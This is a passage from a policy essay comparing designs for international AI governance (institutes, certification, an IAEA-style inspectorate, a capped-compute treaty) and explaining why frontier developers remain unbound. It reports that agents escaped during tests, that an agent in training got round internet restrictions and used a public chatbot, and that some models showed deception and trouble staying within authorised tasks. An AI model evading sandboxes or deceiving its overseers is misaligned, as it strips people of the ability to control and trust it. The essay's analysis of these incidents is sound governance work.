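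The comparison with aviation fails because access to AI is harder to control. An aircraft has to land somewhere, and a country can easily refuse it permission. People can reach a model over the internet or download its weights, and a manufacturer can use AI to design a product without leaving any trace of it in the product. A model can also do harm without entering a market, as the agents that escaped during tests did.

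Dependence also makes certification harder to enforce in AI than in aviation. A small country's airline needs American airports more than American passengers need that airline. In AI, most of the world relies on American models, so a government that enforced a ban on an uncertified United States would cut off its own banks, hospitals and ministries from tools they use every day. Certification would therefore work best against the countries that matter least in frontier AI development.

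Auditors would also need laws that can be compared. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions' laws and guidance cover similar subjects but differ in almost everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea use a property of the model itself, with a numerical trigger. Shared minimum standards would reduce this problem, and auditors can also judge the results of laws. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, checks whether countries' laws meet its standards and assesses how well they work in practice against eleven defined outcomes.

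### An inspectorate, as for nuclear material

States that have given up nuclear weapons tell the IAEA what nuclear material they hold. Its inspectors check by counting and sampling the material, examining seals and cameras, and looking for anything the state left out. The agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. An AI inspectorate would similarly compare developers' declarations of chips, training runs and test results with what its own staff found.

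Nuclear inspections depend on the physical properties of uranium. It is scarce, enriching it takes a specialised plant, and the process leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know what quantity to look for. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a cheap portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy it in under 15 minutes without removing the original. An inspector who confirms that a site has a model therefore can't confirm that nobody else has it. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is too hard to control.

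Chips are much more like uranium than model weights are, because few factories can make them. An inspectorate that tracked chips could therefore learn something about who can train a large model, but much less about who is running one.

There is also a political difference, which may be more serious. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA mainly checks states that do not have nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers agreed to this because they all wanted to stop other states from getting them. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, which lead the field and would each suspect the inspectors of spying for the other. That suspicion has some basis, since states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology.

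The nuclear bargain also gave states that accepted inspection help with civilian nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* includes benefit sharing among the building blocks of an international system, alongside red lines and compliance mechanisms. Affordable access to good models would give most countries a reason to accept inspectors, but it offers nothing to a country that already builds the best ones.

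### A joint laboratory, as at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries build machines that none of them would pay for alone. Twelve states founded it in 1954. Members contribute according to their national income, have one vote each on the council, and publish its research results.

Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project on this pattern, with large computing resources and leading researchers who would study how to make models reliable and hard to misuse. The project could get the frontier models it needs only through agreements with developers. Companies would be reluctant to agree, because researchers with deep access could copy a model's weights or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest that designing evaluations may need only the access customers have, while studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, but perhaps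 not those of the newest models. They also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies where their advice matters most, and propose joint appointments to limit this.

CERN has no commercial rivals, so its members lose nothing when they share results. A public AI laboratory would compete for staff and chips with companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, while CERN's annual budget is between one and two billion Swiss francs. If the laboratory published everything, it would help those companies and anyone else who wanted a powerful model.

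In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more radical design, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to build the most advanced AI. This answers the commercial objection by removing the rivals, but it makes the laboratory a monopoly that depends on a worldwide ban, which would be hard to verify.

Joint science can at least bring rivals together. The United States, China and Russia are members of ITER, the fusion project in France that Ho and colleagues also use as a model. But the members signed their agreement in 2006 and do not expect research to begin before 2034.

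### A treaty that halts or caps development

Some campaigners want governments to stop the most dangerous AI development altogether. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges them to act now instead of waiting for another warning. In Chapter 8 of a book-length essay, Aguirre (2025) proposes a way to prevent the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas).

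The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out the articles in full:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further.
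- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 must first submit the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s may operate only in monitored facilities.
- States ban research that would make AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify.
- An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus and pays for the system. A technical body under a director general does the daily work.

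If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach the cap of 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule quickly but could hardly break the cap.

The research ban is the most contentious part of the draft, but the draft needs it. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, in about two and a half years a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that takes 10^26 today, so the cap would allow models close to the present frontier. Scher and colleagues assumed a threefold improvement, which only delays the problem. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to interview. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and any one of them could come up with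 a new idea.

One article of the draft gives member states only a summary of the technical body's test results, while another requires that body to pass everything it receives or generates to Washington and Beijing. An American company would have good reason to ask which rule applied to its models. Surprise inspections of suspected sites also need the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

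Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the will to sign such a treaty, that the United States would give up its lead, and that states could abuse the treaty's monitoring powers. They think the danger justifies the treaty anyway. Someone who puts the risk of extinction far below their benchmark of 10 percent, or who expects safety research to keep pace, would reasonably disagree. The draft's institutions are hard to defend without the premise that the danger is this serious.

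### One model, four bodies

Suppose states have agreed that outsiders must test any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a new model, and its own tests show that the model can do this. The table shows how four designs would handle the case. It leaves out the joint laboratory, which has no authority over other developers. The times are rough estimates based on existing tests, the nuclear record and the draft treaty.

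| | Network of institutes | Certified countries | Inspectorate | Treaty with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | The home institute, if the developer reports it; then the others, if the home government agrees | The national regulator; the international body may not hear until its next audit | The inspectorate, from a required declaration or a visit | The technical body, before training begins, because the planned run exceeds the cap |
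| Who tests | The home institute, perhaps with a partner | The developer or an outside firm, under the regulator's supervision | International inspectors at the developer's site | Nobody, if the treaty works, because the model never exists |
| Who decides | The developer, unless national law gives the government a say | The national regulator | A board of member states | The cap itself; only the technical body can grant an exception, and the United States or China can veto it |
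| How long it takes | Two to six weeks for tests, with no deadline for a decision | Weeks at home; months or years to act against a weak regulator | Days to enter; months or years if the board has to force the issue | No delay for a declared run; 24 hours to enter a suspected site, once both Council members agree |
| If the developer refuses | Bad publicity | It loses its licence | Its home state is in breach, and the board can go to the Security Council | Its home state must stop it or face sanctions, and in the last resort force |
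| If the home state is not a member | The institutes wait for the public release | Members close their markets and withhold chips | Inspectors have no right to enter | Members withhold chips, then impose sanctions, and may sabotage or attack data centres |

Because the treaty's trigger comes before training, it gives the earliest warning but also prohibits many harmless models along with the dangerous one. The other three designs are triggered by a model's capabilities, so they apply only once the model exists, and the developer learns of those capabilities first.

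The slowest step is forcing an unwilling state to comply. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three months after the request, the Security Council called on North Korea to let the inspectors in, but imposed no penalty. Iran's secret enrichment plant was exposed in August 2002, and the first UN sanctions came more than four years later. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would double seven times in that period.

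Market closure can be much faster, since one government can order it. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh within days of the bombing of a Russian airliner that had taken off from there. Certification is therefore the best option when the home state is small and outside the system, and the network is the quickest when all the states involved are on friendly terms.

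None of the four can compel the United States or China. Scher and colleagues come closest to acknowledging this in their draft treaty. Because each Council member can veto action against itself, the remaining remedy is a "Protective Action", which a state may take alone and which can include military strikes. Using that remedy between two nuclear powers could be as dangerous as the violation.

### How bodies grow

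In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) point out that the world has already governed dangers such as nuclear weapons and infectious disease. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once led the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. But most of the bodies that govern such dangers took a long time to become useful inspectors.

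| Body | How it began | When it gained a strong power | Years | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957, mainly to promote and safeguard civilian nuclear energy | 1997, wider access to look for undeclared activities | 40 | Iraq's hidden weapons programme |
| ICAO | 1947, to set standards | 1999, compulsory audits of every member | 52 | Crashes, and separate American checks on foreign regulators from 1992 |
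| FATF | 1989, as a G7 task force without a treaty | 2000, a public list of uncooperative countries | 11 | Frustration with financial havens |
| Chemical weapons organisation | 1997, with surprise inspections in its treaty | At once | 0 | Decades of negotiation beforehand |

The IAEA is the most instructive case. Its first safeguards, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 extended safeguards to most states' declared material, but inspectors still went mostly to sites that governments had declared. Iraq pursued part of its weapons programme at a site they visited regularly. Member states agreed on the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors see more places at short notice, only after this became known. Each state must accept the protocol separately, and Iran has never ratified it.

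In 1946 the United States proposed a more ambitious body, an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. No country would have been able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency was founded eleven years later. Even when a treaty grants strong powers, states may not use them. The chemical weapons treaty allows any member to request a surprise inspection, but none ever has.

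This record favours starting small, because a modest body can recruit staff, earn trust and be ready when a shock changes what governments will accept. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) draws on older regimes to warn that a single central body can be slow and brittle. Ho and colleagues note that a club of like-minded states may find it harder to enlist others later. Forty years is also far too long for AI, and plans should not depend on a shock that moves governments but is still recoverable.

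Designers can shorten the wait for new powers by providing for them in the founding text. Scher and colleagues would let the director general tighten a compute threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the Council must approve the change, and would require a review conference every three years. A charter could go further and attach new powers to defined events. For instance, if an AI agent escaped a test and entered computers in another member state, inspectors might gain access to the developer responsible without a further vote. Governments may accept such a clause more easily while each still expects the next escape to involve another country's developer.

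## Why the most capable developers have not been bound

None of the proposed standing bodies exists yet. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any agreement between governments has stopped or delayed a frontier model. This does not count models held back by a company's own decision or by an order from a single government. A developer could also have postponed a release after two governments spoke to it privately, without disclosing the reason.

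### Looking for a counterexample

In the nearest case, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in late June 2026 to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving access customer by customer. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request grew out of conversations with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy. The US government was trying to slow the spread of a frontier model, but it acted without other governments.

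European privacy law has interrupted or delayed access to AI products. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority. That June, Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot because the Irish regulator wanted more information. All EU member states share the law behind these decisions, so the two cases are arguably a partial exception to the lack of binding international rules for leading developers. But both cases concerned personal data, and the products stayed available elsewhere.

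Export controls on chips are nearly an exception to the claim that intergovernmental coordination has not bound the most capable developers. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and early the next year the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict equipment made by their own companies. Three governments thus coordinated a policy that makes frontier models harder to train. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. However, nobody has shown that the controls delayed a particular model, and the Chinese models they affected were behind the frontier anyway, perhaps partly because of the controls. Governments can evidently work together to hold back developers in other countries.

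### Two home states in a contest

American policy has treated AI as a contest with China under both recent presidents. Joe Biden introduced the chip controls, and his 2024 national security memorandum on AI put American leadership first among its aims. Donald Trump's 2025 plan for AI is called *Winning the Race*. His administration has been open about wanting American laboratories to outpace Chinese ones, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. In 2017, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A government that sees AI as a race will be reluctant to slow its own companies, even if it signs safety commitments.

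The chip controls also show how much one home state can do by itself. Between April and December 2025, the United States three times changed which chips Chinese developers could buy, without negotiating a treaty. In April the Trump administration began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, which in practice halted its sale to China. By August it was allowing sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that China could buy the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25 percent.

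The US government has similar power over American developers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case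 in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

That dispute was about how a customer may use a model, so it provides little evidence about whether Washington could stop a company from building one. It does show that Washington used its leverage to resist a restriction that Anthropic wanted to keep. That leverage had limits, because one court ruled against the government and Anthropic went on releasing some of the world's most capable models.

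When the administration turned to safety, it chose self-regulation. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump described it as "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

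Washington's refusal explains the past two years well, but the period before less well. From the Bletchley summit until January 2025, the US government signed the summit texts and the Council of Europe's convention. It also ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, an order that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Yet it asked developers only for reports and promises, and never asked them to accept a limit. China is stricter in some ways. Since August 2023 it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, though the rules mostly concern content the government forbids. Both countries can bind their developers, and do so when it serves their own purposes.

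### Slow negotiations and fast releases

Diplomacy is also much slower than model development. OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That is an average of roughly ten weeks between models. The table shows how many releases at that pace would fit into each of several negotiations.

| Arrangement | From proposal to result | Releases at one every ten weeks |
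|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Under a week to agree in principle | 0 |
| G7 code of conduct | 5 months | 2 |
| Manchester Compact, if it is on time | 12 months | 5 |
| Council of Europe convention | About 2 years to draft | 10 |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | More than 5 years, from the draft AI Act to enforcement | 27 |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that even the policy measures then under way were at least a year behind AI's progress. The EU's experience fits this complaint. ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

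Still, slow negotiation is partly a symptom of weak political will. Negotiators completed the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests in under two weeks, nearly five years after formal talks had begun, because by then both leaders wanted it. The White House did not need to negotiate with other governments before asking OpenAI to stagger a release. A well-chosen rule also does not need rewriting for every model. For example, a duty to report an escaped agent within 24 hours would apply to next year's systems as well as this year's. Slowness is a more serious obstacle for rules tied to a particular capability or amount of computation, which can go out of date during the talks.

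### Agreements that ask for little

Governments agreed quickly on the incident channel because it demanded so little, which raises an older question about what compliance is worth. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, disputed other scholars' conclusion that enforcement matters less than people think. Those scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaties even though penalties are rare.

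Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that the high compliance rate might come from the choice of treaties. Governments foresee which rules would be burdensome and refuse or weaken them before signing, so the treaties that remain are mostly ones that states would have had little trouble keeping anyway. The important measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements offer larger gains from cheating and therefore need stronger enforcement. A record of states keeping undemanding promises without penalties does not show that they would keep demanding ones on the same terms.

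The record of company pledges roughly fits the theory, though two observations are a weak test. Most of the Seoul signatories published a safety framework, which was fairly easy to do, but several leading developers later weakened or dropped the more demanding promise to pause unilaterally. Neither promise carried a penalty for breaking it.

The usual reply is that weak agreements can be strengthened over time. Under the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, governments shared data but did not have to cut their use of any chemicals. Two years later the Montreal Protocol committed its parties to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and by 1992 they had agreed to eliminate most of them by 1996.

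Something similar has begun in AI, through domestic and European law. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework* based on the definitions in California's law and the EU's AI Act. It covers released models and, in some cases, the risk that an internal model gets round human oversight. The Seoul text did not oblige anyone to write this much. However, the ozone agreements deepened under favourable conditions. Scientists had found an ozone hole over Antarctica, and the protocol restricted trade with states that did not join. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes they could sell, whereas no AI developer has a substitute for a more capable model.

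### What would make a limit worth honouring

A simple game shows how much enforcement a deep agreement needs. Two parties, A and B, which could be companies or states, have each promised to keep their next model below a limit. Each can honour the promise or break it in secret. The numbers give the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

| | B honours | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A honours | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
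| A breaks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by breaking the limit whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B honours it and 2 instead of 1 if B breaks it. The same is true for B, so both break it and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both honoured it.

Now suppose that an inspector catches a violation with probability p, and that the violator then pays a penalty F. Breaking the limit costs pF on average, so honouring it pays when

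pF ≥ 1

If inspectors catch one violation in four, F must be at least 4, which is as much as the violator could hope to win. The next table applies this to a fine of €600 million, the largest the EU could impose on a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Largest gain that a €600 million fine would deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | €60 million |
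| 25% | 4 | €150 million |
| 50% | 2 | €300 million |
| 90% | 1.1 | €540 million |

Such a company takes in €150 million in less than three days, and a lead of several months over its rivals could be worth far more. At the same odds, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would deter a gain of only $250,000. The EU's power to withdraw a model from its market is probably the greater threat. When a state breaks a limit, no court can collect a fine, and the likeliest penalty is that the other side stops honouring the limit too. That threat can be enough in this game if the parties expect to play many rounds and value the next round at least half as much as the current one. It fails if either party believes that whoever builds the next model first will win for good.

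The result changes if both sides would rather stop together than win. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each and breaking the limit alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner would have to live with a model that nobody can control. If B honours the limit, A now does better by honouring it too, even without a penalty. But if A expects B to cheat, A will still cheat, since it gets 2 when both cheat and only 1 when it is left behind. A should therefore honour the limit if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that B will. If being left behind is a disaster worth −2 instead of 1, A needs to be at least 80 percent confident. Inspection is still useful, mainly to reassure each side that the other is complying.

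In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop. This is a prisoner's dilemma between states. On 12 September he published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably the same day. Altman had already raised a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting, although Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought that agreement among rivals might be difficult.

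Executives risk little by publicly supporting a slowdown, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do if a rival pulled ahead. But they are more consistent with the second game than the first. If the laboratories are waiting for one another, modest verification could achieve a lot among the American companies. It would do much less between Washington and Beijing, where neither government has said it would rather stop together than win.

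### Antitrust law and the alleged slowdown agreement

AI companies need to talk to reassure one another, but some of those talks are risky under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the public exchange of 12 September was part of an illegal agreement to slow development, and that the slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

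The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. Courts do not usually infer one from rivals saying similar things, and approving of an essay is different from planning to withhold products. If there was an agreement, the companies' intentions may not help them much. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that an association cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The case for a slowdown comes close to making the same argument.

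Amodei had anticipated the difficulty, and his essay asked the government to mediate discussions between laboratories, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year, while it was being drafted. By September the politics were less favourable. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies asking for both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*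 describes the request as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei's essay had asked for.

Specialists mostly think that an antitrust exemption is unnecessary. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about one. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities, such as Justice Department letters stating whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. Several did not trust Congress to write a sensible exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.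 Hanley and Rao, who are critics of the industry, call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

Antitrust law explains little about why governments have not bound developers. It restricts private agreements, not compliance with a statutory limit, and the lawsuit came nearly three years after Bletchley. The lawsuit matters because, while governments decline to set a limit, the companies would have to agree on one themselves, and even a weak lawsuit can persuade their lawyers to keep them out of talks. A government that wanted joint restraint could remove this obstacle if it made that restraint a legal requirement.

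### Why OpenAI held back in 2026

Some developers restrained themselves anyway. OpenAI's record is the best documented, because the company published accounts of several episodes.

| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Failures in internal use that earlier tests had missed |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability |
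| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent in training got round internet restrictions and used a public chatbot |
| Reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests |

OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that these decisions were very expensive and delayed its research. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The suspension after the September incident, in which models exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses, lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline. It can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of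 an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

OpenAI most likely paused training because its own systems had failed in ways it could not ignore. Both pauses followed incidents, and staff had seen the failures before the July pause for themselves. The company's safety framework also contributed, since one reason OpenAI gave in August was that Astra might meet the framework's highest threshold for hacking. Sceptics of voluntary frameworks should take this seriously as evidence that a threshold a company sets for itself can lead to expensive action. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023, so the idea did not come from the Seoul summit of 2024.

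Other pressures are harder to rule out. Former researchers had issued public warnings and employees had resigned. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage might have been a motive for pausing training, but the extra monitoring makes this less plausible because it also uses computing power. On 2 August, about two weeks before OpenAI announced the first pause, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. The company's August account does not mention that power, or any government or international commitment. Companies do not always give all their reasons, but no public evidence connects the pauses to an intergovernmental arrangement.

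OpenAI's shelved model is a similar case. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, had explained the decision by the company's own standards. The Wall Street Journal found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, which were good reasons to hold it back. Customers waited a few weeks for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November instead, though British testers found signs of deception in that model too.

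Companies tend to show this kind of restraint when they are themselves in danger. A developer whose agent breaks into another firm faces lawsuits, embarrassment and perhaps the theft of its own models, so it has good reason to tighten its security. Its incentives are weaker when the harm would fall mainly on strangers or appear years later. OpenAI seems to accept that goodwill is not enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but does not say who should require it.

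### The case against binding limits now

Many people think the absence of binding limits is fortunate. Some argue that governments do not yet know what to limit, because every available measure has weaknesses, and that a treaty would preserve today's mistakes. An overly strict cap could delay better medicines or the software that defends hospitals from hackers, and those losses would be real even though nobody could count them. Trump has claimed that strongly enforced regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", which is hard to reconcile with the companies' own requests for it.

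A second objection is that limits protect whoever is already ahead. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford compliance staff that a small one cannot. But it applies less to a rule covering only frontier models, whose developers already spend billions.

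A government with the power to forbid a model on safety grounds might also use that power to punish a company it disliked, or to obtain a version with fewer restrictions for its army. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a practical concern. Some American companies that had welcomed Trump's hands-off approach were unhappy with the vetting his administration proposed in June. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some in the industry longed for the kind of regulation Biden had favoured. Their complaint suggests that informal pressure, such as a telephone call from an official, can be worse for a developer than a published rule, because the developer can challenge the rule in court.

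These objections are strongest against a fixed worldwide cap on capability, which would be difficult to measure and perhaps harder to undo. They also apply to limits on one country's developers alone, if rivals abroad would quickly take their place. They are much weaker against requiring developers to keep unreleased models off the open internet, or to tell the authorities promptly when one gets out. Neither rule requires deciding how intelligent AI should be allowed to become, and OpenAI already follows the first voluntarily.
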